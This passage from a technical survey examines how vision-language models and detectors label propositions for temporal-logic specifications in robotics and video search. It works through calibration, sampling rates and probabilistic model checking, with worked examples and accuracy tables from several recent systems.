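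Raising 0.975 to the power N assumes that errors are independent, but this matters little in a short run. Without that assumption, the probability of a run with no errors is at least 1 − 0.025N, because the individual error probabilities can at worst add up. For five evaluations this bound is 0.875, close to the 0.881 that independence gives, but it falls to zero at 40. Real errors probably cluster because consecutive frames look alike. Clustering makes an error-free run more likely than the product suggests, but a wrong label can then persist for many frames.

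The guarantee's more serious assumption is that the validation images come from the same distribution as the images the robot will see. Yang and colleagues state this requirement, but apply the same thresholds and 0.975 figure to a robot arm that has to remove red blocks from a table and leave the yellow ones. They give a bound of 0.975³, or 0.93, for this task. Accuracy on street scenes is very weak evidence that the detector can tell a red block from a yellow one.

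The share of "true" labels that are correct depends on how often the proposition is true, so a figure measured on one street may not hold on another. Suppose a detector labels 90% of green lights and 1.6% of all other lights as green. If half of the lights are green, 98.3% of its "green" labels are correct, but at a crossing where the light is green only 5% of the time, 75% are correct.

If the score stays between the thresholds, the controller waits forever, which satisfies "never cross without a green light" but not "eventually reach the other side". Waiting also works only if the system controls when events happen. A reward machine that monitors a robot cannot pause the scene, so staying in its current state while the window's label is "uncertain" has the same effect as recording the window as shut.

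### Answers that may be "unknown"

Sometimes no threshold can help because the image doesn't contain the answer. For example, a robot looking at a cup from the front can't see whether it is empty. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) lets the robot plan to gather the missing information. It replaces each proposition P with two others, "P is known to be true" and "P is known to be false". If neither holds, P is unknown, and only then can the planner use information-gathering actions, such as looking into the cup from above. The planner may assume whichever outcome helps the plan, and it plans again if the observation turns out differently.

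Zhao and colleagues derive the third value from the VLM's answers to separate yes-no questions, because their prompts forbid the answer "Unknown". For a container, the questions are whether there is too little information to decide, whether the model is confident either way, whether it believes the container is empty, and whether it believes the container has contents. The four answers can combine in sixteen ways, only three of which are coherent. Still, the approach preserves the distinction between unknown and false, which Pix2Pred loses by recording "unknown" as false.

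The approach makes wrong observations hard to correct, because the planner assumes that observations are accurate and a known value never becomes unknown again. The robot can plan to look inside a drawer only if the value for whether it is empty is unknown. If the VLM wrongly reports that the drawer is empty, the robot can no longer plan to look inside, and only a chance observation would correct the mistake.

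Zhao and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on symbolic tasks that use real photographs, with ten runs per task. It cleared out a drawer with unknown contents in 80% of runs, compared with 10% for the best alternative. In a task that required weighing sealed boxes to find the empty ones, it succeeded in 70% of runs and the alternatives in none. When everything was in view from the start, it succeeded in every run, as did a system in which a VLM described the scene and a language model planned from the description. The alternatives used pretrained models to choose the actions, whereas Zhao and colleagues used a symbolic planner, so the results reflect the whole design, not just the third truth value.

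### Combining evidence from several images

Three truth values cannot express how likely a guess is to be right. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) presents RoVLaP, a planning system for household robots that keeps a probability for each proposition and updates it with every new image.

The probabilities come from the tokens "true" and "false", normalised as above. Azran and colleagues see no reason to expect p to be near 0.5 for a bowl shut inside a cabinet. VLMs mostly learn from questions about things in the image, so a question about a hidden object is unlike their training data. The prompt therefore allows a third answer, "null". If "null" is the most likely token, the system sets p to 0.5.

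To combine a new p with the current probability b, RoVLaP adds their log-odds:

logit(b_new) = logit(b) + logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is the same as multiplying the odds. Starting from 0.5, one image with p = 0.8 gives odds of 4 to 1, and a second such image raises them to 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. An image with p = 0.5 changes nothing, which is right when the bowl is out of sight.

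The rule treats each image as independent evidence. Ten nearly identical frames with p = 0.8 give odds of about a million to one, even if the same reflection misled the model in all ten. The rule also does not account for change. If ten frames have shown a closed drawer, with p = 0.2 for "open" each time, it takes ten frames at 0.8 after the drawer opens to bring the estimate back to 0.5. A system that relies on this rule for temporal logic has to handle the effects of actions separately, or it will register events late.

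Azran and colleagues prove that enough observations of an unchanging scene lead to a plan that works, provided the VLM is "weakly calibrated", meaning that for every observation the probability of the correct value exceeds that of the incorrect value by at least some fixed positive margin. For visible propositions, this puts p on the correct side of 0.5 every time, so rounding it would never give a wrong label. The condition is therefore about as demanding as assuming labels without errors, although they describe it as weaker. It also differs from ordinary calibration, since a calibrated model that reports 0.8 is wrong a fifth of the time.

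The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. They use GPT-4.1 and a version of ViPlan's household tasks in which the robot gets no information about hidden objects.

| Task difficulty | VLM chooses actions | VLM gives yes-no labels to a planner | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Medium | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| Hard | 33.3% | 0.0% | 66.7% |

The percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, one fourteenth and one ninth, which suggests that each group had few tasks. On medium and hard tasks, RoVLaP's first plan was valid as often as the first plan based on yes-no labels (50.0% and 22.2% of the time, respectively). Its advantage on these tasks must have come later, from combining observations and from the rules about when to replan. RoVLaP replans when its accumulated belief no longer supports the plan, so one contradictory answer from the VLM need not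 trigger a new plan. On hard tasks, it called the planner 1.9 times on average, compared with 10.3 times for the system with yes-no labels.

### The smallest set of likely labels

Separate probabilities for each proposition don't show which combinations are plausible. For example, a cube may probably be on the table and possibly be in the drawer, but it can't be in both places. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) presents PRaVaSS, an algorithm that removes impossible combinations and keeps the most probable of the rest. Each combination assigns a truth value to every proposition, so it is a label in 2^P.

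Let p_f be the probability that proposition f is true. If the propositions were independent, the probability of a label ℓ would be the product

β̃(ℓ) = ∏ p_f (over all f in ℓ) × ∏ (1 − p_f) (over all f not in ℓ)

The second step removes the labels that violate a constraint and rescales the others:

β(ℓ) = β̃(ℓ) / Z if ℓ satisfies the constraints, and 0 otherwise

Z is the sum of β̃ over all permitted labels. The output is the smallest set of labels whose probabilities under β add up to at least a chosen threshold θ.

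Azran and Keren give a worked example that includes two facts with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, exactly one of which is true. In the drawer scene, these could be c, "the cube is in the drawer", and t, "the cube is on the table".

| Label | Product β̃ | After the constraint β |
|---|---|---|
| {t} | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.78 |
| {c, t} | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0 |
| ∅ | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.22 |

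Z is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. The constraint raises the probability of t from 0.70 to 0.78, because the evidence against c now counts as evidence for t. With θ = 0.75, the set contains only {t}. With θ = 0.9, it contains both {t} and {c}, so a cautious planner has to find a plan that works wherever the cube is.

Existing software can derive the constraints, as groups of mutually exclusive propositions, from the formal description of the planning problem. Like any other part of a specification, they can be wrong. In the example, neither c nor t is true while the gripper is carrying the cube, so the constraint rules out the correct label. Similarly, in Azran and Keren's groceries environment, an item can fall on the floor, but the task description places every item either on a table or in the gripper.

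With n propositions there are 2^n labels, too many to list for a large scene. PRaVaSS starts from the label in which every proposition has its more likely value. It changes one proposition at a time, always continuing from the most probable label it has not yet examined, and stops when the total probability of the permitted labels reaches θ. With θ = 0.99 and a limit of ten seconds, this succeeded on 97% of test images, compared with 76% for listing every label.

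The key measurement is coverage, the share of images whose true label is in the set. The figures below are for GPT-4.1 with adjusted probabilities.

| Environment | Coverage of the single most likely label | Coverage at θ = 0.90 | Average set size | Coverage at θ = 0.99 | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks and spheres | 79% | 93% | 4 | 98% | 19 |
| Groceries on tables | 28% | 78% | 27 | 96% | 248 |
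| Household with hidden objects | 52% | 86% | 1,039 | 94% | 14,548 |

The first column shows the risk of simply rounding each answer. The groceries environment has 25 propositions. If errors were independent, 95% accuracy on each proposition would make the whole label correct in only 28% of images, which is the rate Azran and Keren measured. The household averages are large because a minority of images have huge sets. In a later run with θ = 0.90, the average over the middle half of the images was 56.

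Azran and Keren also gave the sets to a planner, which looked for the largest set that a single plan could handle. Compared with planning from the most likely label, this raised the success rate from 71% to 80% with groceries and from 17% to 33% with blocks. The sets helped with the blocks only when combined with the full list of constraints. With a weaker list, the success rate was 16%. The blocks result is hard to reconcile with the coverage figures. The most likely label was correct in 79% of images, and plans based on the true label always succeeded, yet plans based on the most likely label succeeded only 17% of the time. This makes the coverage figures a safer measure of label quality.

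### How well calibrated the probabilities are

The threshold θ means what it says only if the probabilities are calibrated. Among all the cases in which a calibrated model gives p = 0.8, the proposition is true in 80%. Azran and Keren did not rely on GPT-4.1's raw probabilities. They applied Platt scaling, which fits two numbers a and b to labelled examples and replaces each p with

p′ = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

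where σ is the inverse of logit. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, for example, a raw 0.99 becomes 0.91. The fitting used between 200 and 1,000 labelled images per environment, so the results do not describe a VLM used without any labelled data.

Some error remained after this adjustment. In the groceries environment with θ = 0.90, the sets had an average total probability of 91% but contained the true label only 78% of the time (their coverage). In the household environment, the probability of the most likely label was too low, averaging 40% when the label was correct in 52% of images. In the later run, probability and coverage differed by at most 11 percentage points for θ between 0.90 and 0.99, and by at most 20 points for any θ.

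Other models varied much more. With θ = 0.90 in the blocks environment, coverage was as follows.

| Model | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44% |

Each model had its own Platt scaling, but the larger Qwen model still did worse than the smaller one. A designer who changes the model therefore has to measure calibration again, even when moving to a larger version of the same model.

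Coverage can fall short because the individual probabilities are wrong or because the errors are correlated, whereas the product formula assumes they are independent. Azran and Keren simulated the second case with a shared disturbance, such as bad lighting, that corrupted several propositions at once while each individual probability remained exactly right. The true probability of the sets differed from the stated one by at most 4.4 percentage points, although the sets became up to 4.6 times as large as necessary. This suggests that the much larger shortfalls in the table come mainly from wrong individual probabilities. The simulation used GPT-4.1's probabilities and an invented disturbance, so it cannot establish whether the same is true for the other models.

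For a logical specification, the calibration of each proposition matters more than the coverage of whole labels. A single Platt curve fitted to all propositions can be well calibrated on average while p is too high for the drawer and too low for the window, and a rule against opening the window depends only on the window's p. A designer should therefore plot confidence against accuracy separately for each proposition, at least for those that can end an episode or trigger a reward.

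### Distances instead of questions

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines propositions by example images instead of questions. A pretrained encoder converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and similar scenes have embeddings that are close together. For "the drawer is open", an engineer would supply one or more pictures of an open drawer. The proposition is true at time t if the distance from the current embedding to the nearest example is at most a threshold ε. The temporal operators work much as they do in LTL.

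This avoids ambiguous wording but introduces other ambiguities. The embedding describes the whole image, so moving the cube can change the distance even when the drawer has not moved. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the encoder separates the relevant conditions, and that its propositions are hard to interpret.

The threshold comes from recorded runs with a true label for every frame. One option is to choose the ε with the best F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The other is conformal calibration, which gives a guarantee. For each calibration run, take the largest distance among the frames in which the proposition is really true. Any smaller threshold would miss at least one of those frames. Sort these distances over all n runs and set ε to the k-th smallest, where

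k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

With 40 runs and α = 0.1, k is 37. In a new run, the probability that every true frame gets the label "true" is then at least 1 − α, or 90%.

This guarantee improves on 0.975^N because it covers the whole run, regardless of the run's length or how strongly its frames depend on each other. But it requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, which roughly means that all the runs come from the same source and their order carries no information. A policy that is still learning violates this condition because its behaviour keeps moving away from that in the recorded runs.

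The guarantee also covers only missed events. A threshold so large that every frame counts as "true" would satisfy it. A designer wants high recall for "never open the window", but for "open the drawer", high recall does not prevent reward for a closed drawer. The procedure does not depend on embeddings, so one could replace the distance with 1 − p and calibrate a VLM's answers in the same way. Azran and Keren list such calibration as future work.

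In a simulated navigation task, the conformal threshold raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. On recordings of real robots from the DROID dataset, Kapoor and colleagues compared their method with a VLM that judged whether each phase of a task was complete. Their method had an average F1 score of 0.813 over five tasks, and the VLM had 0.390. The VLM was the two-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, a small model from 2024, and the encoder in their method had been trained on DROID, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a current VLM would answer such questions.

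In a second test on DROID, the method detected "the robot has released the object" with a recall of 1.000 but a precision of 0.162, because an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just released it. Only 16.3% of the labels were correct, so the method must have labelled nearly every frame as a release. It still got the order of grasp and release right in every episode, but the test included only episodes in which a grasp preceded a release, so a "release" label that was always true would also have passed.

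## Labelling sequences: sampling, events and recorded video

A temporal formula is evaluated over a sequence of labels, and an episode or video can have thousands of frames. Whoever applies the model must choose which frames to give it, and whether to give them singly or together. This choice matters most for propositions that are true only for an instant. It also affects what the formula means, because operators such as "next" count positions in the label sequence, and neighbouring positions may be a fraction of a second or several seconds apart.

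### Lasting conditions and momentary events

Parac and Ardon distinguish lasting propositions from momentary ones. A lasting proposition, such as "the drawer is open", stays true until something changes it. A momentary proposition, such as "a red box was just picked up", is true only at the step when the event happens, even though the box never comes back.

One image is usually enough to show that the drawer is open, because it still looks open a minute later, but one image is rarely enough to show the pickup. A view of the room without the red box looks the same one step after the pickup as it does fifty steps after, and it also looks the same if the box is behind the camera. The evidence for the pickup is a difference between two frames. Choi, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding*, label frames one at a time and report that their system can find "man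 on a horse" but not "man falling from a horse".

Some momentary propositions are easy to detect. In GeoGrid, "the agent is on a red object" is momentary because it stops being true as soon as the agent moves to another cell, but a single frame is enough to show it. Pickups and falls are harder to detect because they are changes.

Temporal formulas can define some events as changes in lasting conditions. The formula ¬d ∧ X d is true when the drawer is shut now and open at the next step, so it describes the drawer opening and needs labels only for d. However, one missed frame within a long run of "open" labels produces a false closing and a false opening. With a first-person camera, the method fails for pickups because the box leaves the view whenever the agent turns away.

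Missing an event is also worse than missing a condition. The model can miss the open drawer in one frame and still detect it in the next. But if it misses the pickup of the red box, no later frame makes the proposition true, and the reward machine stays in the wrong state.

### How RM-VLM labels an episode

For lasting conditions in the manipulation environment, Parac and Ardon show the VLM every tenth frame and interpolate the labels in between. Their dataset has a million steps in 1,000 trajectories, so the VLM judges about 100 frames from each. If two neighbouring samples have the same label, the frames between them get that label. If a drawer is shut at step 20 and open at step 30, interpolation can place the change up to nine steps too early or too late. This error hardly matters if the drawer stays open for a hundred steps. In GeoGrid, where the agent may stand on an object for a single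 step, the VLM labels every frame.

In the pickup environment, the VLM has to find the frame at which an object disappears. It sees every frame of the episode, numbered in order, and answers −1 if the object never disappears. The prompt describes a pickup as the red box being large and centred in one frame and gone in the next, while the camera has not moved. Under the prompt's rules, a box "merely being out of view" has not disappeared, but the VLM should count a pickup if the agent walks right up to the box and the box never appears again.

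Each episode takes six queries, one per object, and the answers determine the five propositions. If the red box vanishes at frame 212, both "a red object was just picked up" and "a box was just picked up" are true at that frame. Asking when each object disappears, instead of asking for a yes or no at each frame, also limits each object to one disappearance, so the VLM cannot label the same pickup in three consecutive frames.

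Because the VLM's frame number may be slightly off, Parac and Ardon move it to the nearest pickup action within four frames. They can do this because the dataset records the agent's actions. The correction would not work for an event caused by someone other than the agent, such as a person taking the box off the table. The correction can also choose the wrong action. The agent that collected the data acted randomly a tenth of the time, so it presumably made some pickup attempts with nothing in front of it, and one of these could be closer to the VLM's answer than the real pickup is.

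The rule about a box that never appears again depends on later frames, so the question works only for finished episodes. A reward machine running during an episode needs labels immediately, so Parac and Ardon train a small network on the VLM's answers to detect pickups from two consecutive frames.

The length of recordings is another limit. Parac and Ardon left out eight of the 5,000 episodes because they did not fit into the model's context of 262,144 tokens, though no episode lasts more than 800 steps. An hour-long recording of a robot would exceed the limit and have to go to the model in pieces. A box that is out of view at the end of one piece and absent from the next would be hard to classify. The method worked well on episodes within the limit, and these labels were much more accurate than those for the drawer and the fully open window, though the scenes are also simpler.

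### What falls between two samples

Suppose the robot performs the drawer task and the VLM labels every tenth frame.

| Step | In the scene | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The arm reaches for the handle | ∅ |
| 30 | The drawer is open | {d} |
| 40 | The arm carries the cube | {d} |
| 50 | The arm carries the cube | {d} |
| 60 | The cube is in the drawer | {d, c} |

At step 43 the robot's elbow pushes the window open, and at step 47 it pushes the window shut again. Every label in the table is correct, and the formula correctly evaluates to "true" for this sequence. But the robot has violated the ban on opening the window. Interpolation doesn't reveal the violation, because the window is shut in the samples immediately before and after it.

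If the labels are correct, dropping frames can make a violated ban appear satisfied or an achieved goal appear unmet, but not the reverse. Sampling every tenth frame catches a one-step event only one time in ten on average, but always catches a condition that lasts at least ten steps. The sampling interval should therefore be no longer than the shortest occurrence that matters, which can differ between propositions. For example, a designer could check the drawer every ten steps and the window at every step.

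Sampling can also merge successive events into one step. If the drawer opens at step 22 and the cube lands in it at step 28, the labels are ∅ at step 20 and {d, c} at step 30. The machine moves to u₁ at step 30 and accepts only at step 40, when it receives c again. If the recording ends at step 30, the formula is false even though the robot completed the task correctly.

The operator X means "at the next sample", so its meaning in seconds depends on the sampling rate. Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2023), in *Specification-Driven Video Search via Foundation Models and Formal Verification*, check driving recordings against the rule

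G((stop sign ∨ red light) → X brake)

They use one frame per second, which gives the driver a second to react. At 30 frames per second, the same formula would require the driver to be braking a thirtieth of a second after the light comes into view.

Sampling can make an "until" formula wrongly true or wrongly false. The formula ¬w U c requires the window to stay shut until the cube is in the drawer. If the window opens briefly between two samples, the formula can be true when it should be false. If c were the momentary event "the gripper lets go of the cube", the samples could miss it, and the formula would be false even though the robot did everything correctly.

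#### Choosing frames by their content

*RT-NeuS* (Liang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a system for answering questions about long videos, replaces the fixed interval with a filter. CLIP first compares every frame with every proposition. If a frame's highest similarity score is below a threshold, the system drops the frame and counts all propositions as false there. A remaining frame becomes a keyframe if its embedding differs enough from the previous keyframe's. The VLM labels each keyframe and two frames on either side of it, and the other remaining frames take the label of the keyframe before them. Together with faster querying, this cuts the total running time by a factor of up to 13.

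Liang and colleagues recommend a low filter threshold because no later step can recover a relevant frame that the filter has discarded. This matters most for bans. They also note that CLIP embeddings respond to cuts, camera motion and the presence of objects, but not to small changes in pose or interaction. The extra frames around each keyframe are meant to catch these small changes, but can do so only if they happen close to a keyframe. With a fixed camera above a table, a window sliding open may change the embedding too little to produce a keyframe.

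### From scores to the probability of a formula

Given one label per frame, checking a formula on a recording is simple. Yang and colleagues wanted to take the detector's uncertainty into account as well. They built a system that searches video collections for clips that satisfy a description such as "never show faces". GPT-4 translates the description into LTL over finite sequences, and the detector Grounded-SAM gives each proposition a confidence score x in each frame. A curve fitted to the detector's results on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, converts this score into a probability:

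M(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−50(x − 0.56)))

The curve is steep, so a score of 0.50 becomes 0.05 while a score of 0.60 becomes 0.88. Scores of 0.64 and above count as 1, and scores of 0.38 and below count as 0.

The program then builds a probabilistic automaton frame by frame. Each frame gets a state for every possible label, and the probability of entering a state is the same product of the propositions' probabilities that PRaVaSS starts from. Each state has a transition to every state of the next frame that has a non-zero probability. A path through the automaton is one possible sequence of labels, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. A probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that satisfy the formula. If the sum is above 0.5, the program returns the video as a search result.

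Here is the calculation for three frames of the drawer task.

| Frame | In the scene | P(d) | P(c) | P(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arm pulls the handle | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | The drawer is open, the cube is in the gripper | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | The gripper is empty above the drawer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

The most likely path has the labels ∅, {d} and {d, c}. Its probability is

(0.8 × 1 × 0.95) × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95) × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.40

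Other paths also satisfy F(d ∧ X F c) ∧ G ¬w. The first half of the formula requires an open drawer in one frame and the cube in the drawer in a later one, which can happen in two ways:

- The cube is in the drawer in frame 3, and the drawer was open in frame 1 or 2. The probability is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.736.
- The cube is not in the drawer in frame 3 but was there in frame 2, and the drawer was open in frame 1. The probability is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.004.

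The window is shut in all three frames with probability 0.95³ = 0.857. The whole formula therefore holds with probability 0.740 × 0.857 = 0.63, and the search returns the clip.

Like PRaVaSS, the calculation assumes that the propositions within a frame are independent of each other. It also assumes that each frame is independent of the one before. All the automaton's states for frame 2 have the same transition probabilities to frame 3, so the probability that a drawer is open in frame 3 is the same whether it was open or shut in frame 2.

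Because errors tend to repeat in neighbouring frames, the result can depend on the length of the video. Suppose the window is shut throughout a video, but a reflection gives it P(w) = 0.05 in every frame. The probability of G ¬w is then 0.95^n for n frames, which is 0.51 for 13 frames and 0.49 for 14. Adding the fourteenth frame changes the verdict from satisfied to violated, although nothing in the scene has changed. If the frames were either all wrong or all right, the probability would stay at 0.95 for any n. Yang and colleagues set low scores to exactly zero, which prevents this decay only for scores below the threshold.

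### How well video search works

Yang and colleagues tested their system on HMDB-51, a dataset of short clips annotated with people's visible characteristics, using rules such as "never reveal gender". With the cut-off at 0.5, about 90% of the clips it returned satisfied the rules (precision), and it returned over 80% of all the clips that satisfied them (recall). On ten-image clips from the driving dataset nuScenes, precision was about 95% and recall was again above 80%.

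Most clips had a probability close to 0 or 1, and more than 95% of the decisions on those clips were correct. Fewer than half of the decisions were correct when the probability was around 0.5, so the intermediate values are of little use as probabilities. All the propositions described visible things, such as a face, a truck or a bicycle, and Yang and colleagues restrict the method to such static descriptions.

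Some of the formulas are also weaker than the sentences they come from. For example, "there are cars after seeing the traffic light" becomes traffic light → X car. Without a G in front, this formula constrains only the first two frames, which are half a second apart at two frames per second. Any video whose first frame shows no traffic light satisfies it.

Choi and colleagues extended the approach in NSVS-TL, a system that finds the scenes in a long video that match a query. It builds the automaton one frame at a time, adding a frame only if the detector finds the query's propositions in it and the frame fits the formula's logical operators. When the model checker finds that the automaton satisfies the formula, the system saves its frames as a scene and starts again with an empty automaton. Leaving out irrelevant frames keeps the automaton small, but neighbouring positions in it may be minutes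 apart in the video, so X no longer refers to a fixed interval of time.

In an example with the propositions "school zone sign" and "children", the second frame shows only children with probability 0.62, only the sign with probability 0.24 and both with probability 0.14. These add up to 1, so the probability that it shows neither is 0. Multiplying two independent probabilities cannot give exactly three possible outcomes, so the system may drop the fourth and rescale the rest. The definition of "until" is also unusual, because it requires the second proposition to stay true once it becomes true. If the robot put the cube in the drawer and took it out again, ¬w U c would still be true by the standard definition, but not by this one.

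The main comparison gave language models a text list of the objects detected in each frame and asked them which frames satisfied the query. On driving videos from Waymo and nuScenes, NSVS-TL's F1 score was 9 to 15% better than GPT-4's. GPT-4's results dropped sharply for videos longer than 1,000 seconds, while NSVS-TL's stayed level up to 2,400 seconds (40 minutes). GPT-4 is far behind current models, which may read such a list much better. An automaton has the advantage of tracking order equally accurately at any video length.

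The choice of detector made a much larger difference than the choice between logic and GPT-4. These are the F1 scores for queries of the form "A until B".

| Detector | Synthetic videos | Waymo | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| YOLOv8, largest version | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| YOLOv8, smallest version | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| CLIP | 0.60 | not tested | not tested |
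| Grounding DINO | 0.30 | not tested | not tested |

A zero-shot labelling function must accept any phrase. CLIP and Grounding DINO do, whereas Mask R-CNN and YOLOv8 recognise only a fixed list of object classes. Choi and colleagues tested CLIP and Grounding DINO only on synthetic videos, where both did worse than Mask R-CNN. These videos are sequences of unrelated photographs, so errors in neighbouring frames should be close to independent, as the calculation assumes, which makes the videos an easy test of the probabilities.

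### Answering questions about long videos

*NeuS-QA* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to select part of a video before a VLM answers a question about it. A language model turns the question into a formula, a smaller VLM scores the propositions at three frames per second, and the model checker finds the segment that satisfies the formula. The answering VLM receives only this segment, with some margin on either side.

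This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 50.4% to 60.1% on LongVideoBench questions about the order of events. Judging from the percentages, the set probably has 228 questions, so the gain would be 22 more correct answers. Two other VLMs each improved from 53.1% to 58.8%.

These gains show that the selected segments are useful, but not that the formulas are right. One example question is what a woman adds as a topping after she pours hot water over granola and spoons yogurt into the bowl. Under LTL semantics, its formula, (pours ∧ spoons) ∧ F topping, requires her to pour and spoon at the same time, in the first frame. In the accompanying illustration, the two actions are twenty frames apart. A roughly correct segment is good enough for a VLM that then processes it, but a reward machine built from this formula would never give a reward.

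### Scoring generated videos

Sharan, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification*, apply the method to videos generated from text prompts. Their system, NeuS-V, translates the prompt into formulas, calculates the probability that the video satisfies them, and converts this into a score. They compared the scores with human ratings of how well each video matched its prompt. For four video generators, the correlation was between 0.48 and 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

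The VLM in NeuS-V takes three consecutive frames at a time. With single frames, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.51. Many of the prompts describe actions, such as a cyclist signalling a turn, so the drop fits the argument that events need more than one image. Sharan and colleagues did not test longer windows because they would not have fitted in the model's context.

*FVScore* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results for NeuS-V on other videos. It attributes this to NeuS-V multiplying probabilities across frames, which pushes most scores towards zero. Doubling the number of frames reduced NeuS-V's correlation with human ratings to about 0.1.

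The FVScore system gives each proposition a sequence of confidence scores over the video and replaces the exact temporal operators with softer ones. "Always" is the average of the scores, "eventually" is the maximum, and "until" is based on the lowest score of the first proposition before the second becomes true. FVScore checks static propositions on keyframes and motion propositions on the video between them. It can express deadlines in seconds, with a tolerance of 0.1 seconds, so it doesn't have to count samples.

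The table gives the correlation with human ratings of how well the video matches the prompt.

| Evaluator | FVBench | EvalCrafter | VideoFeedback | VideoFeedback2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVScore | 0.579 | 0.734 | 0.564 | 0.705 |
| Best alternative | 0.408 | 0.700 | 0.496 | 0.668 |
| A multimodal model that rates the whole video | 0.360 | 0.691 | 0.428 | 0.615 |
| NeuS-V | 0.263 | 0.217 | 0.151 | 0.164 |

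On EvalCrafter, whose prompts mostly describe a single event, asking a model to rate the whole video works almost as well as FVScore. Using separate propositions has a large advantage only on FVBench, which Do and colleagues built themselves to test prompts containing several events with deadlines and exceptions. FVScore also uses examples of rated videos to determine which violations people care about, but its correlation on FVBench is still 0.550 without this step.

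When Do and colleagues replaced FVScore's softer operators with the original LTL operators and left the rest unchanged, the correlation on FVBench fell from 0.550 to 0.091. Even with the softer operators, sampling four times as many frames lowered the correlation to 0.277, and Do and colleagues found that detectors were losing objects in blurred frames.

Matching human ratings is a different aim from detecting violations, and an average is a poor way to check that something never happens. Two videos of 100 frames and the formula G ¬w can illustrate this.

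| Video | Product of probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Window always shut, P(w) = 0.05 in every frame | 0.006 | 0.95 |
| Window open in 5 frames, all labels correct and certain | 0 | 0.95 |

The product rejects both videos, and the average gives both the same high score. A viewer might reasonably forgive five bad frames in a generated clip, but a robot that opened the window for five frames broke the rule. For a ban, it would make more sense to count a violation only when P(w) is high in several consecutive frames. This test separates the two videos but would miss very brief openings.

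## Measured accuracy of the labels

A simulator stores the correct label for every frame, so researchers can count a VLM's mistakes exactly. Parac, Ardon and colleagues did this for each proposition in RM-VLM. Merler and colleagues tested many more models in ViPlan but report only accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct. The table gives the main figures, with "True cases" meaning the share of frames in which the proposition holds.

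| System and model | Scene | Proposition | True cases | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-VLM, Gemma 4 31B | Grid world | Agent is on a red, green or blue object | 5.1–5.5% | 99.6–99.7% | 94.0–95.1% | 98.7–99.1% |
| | | Agent is on a circle | 4.3% | 99.4% | 88.5% | 98.7% |
| | | Agent is on a triangle | 11.4% | 99.5% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| | | All five | 6.3% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 98.9% |
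| | Manipulation | Drawer is unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| | | Window is unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| | | Cube is in the drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| | | Drawer is open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 56.3% | 90.1% |
| | | Window is fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 42.8% | 40.3% |
| | | All five | 38.3% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 85.3% |
| | Pickup | An object of a given colour or shape was just picked up (all five) | 1.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
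| ViPlan, InternVL3.5 38B | Blocks, hard tasks | All | – | 98% | – | – |
| | Household, hard tasks | All | – | 46% | – | – |
| ViPlan, GPT-5.2 | Blocks, hard tasks | All | – | 98% | – | – |
| | Household, hard tasks | All | – | 82% | – | – |

None of the five propositions in the manipulation scene has an accuracy close to the overall 85.7%. Three are at 97% or above, and the other two are far lower. A reward machine that used all five would need all of them to be labeled correctly in the same frame. Based on the accuracy for each proposition, this would happen in between 28% of frames (if no two errors ever occur in the same frame) and 59% (if every other error occurs in a frame where the window proposition is also wrong).

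### Rare propositions

In the grid world, the agent is rarely on an object of the kind in question, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 93.7% of the time but useless, because it would never detect one. The model's 99.6% is much better, but the gap looks small because most of the labels are correct "no" answers. The reported rates give the following results per 1,000 labels.

| | Proposition true | Proposition false | Total |
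|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 62.3 | 3.6 | 65.9 |
| Model answers "no" | 0.7 | 933.4 | 934.1 |
| Total | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

The model's labels are 99.6% accurate, with about four errors per 1,000. Most of the errors are false positives, and only 66 of every 1,000 labels are "yes", so about one "yes" in 18 is wrong. This error rate affects a reward machine for "go to a red object" more directly than overall accuracy does, because the machine changes state on a "yes".

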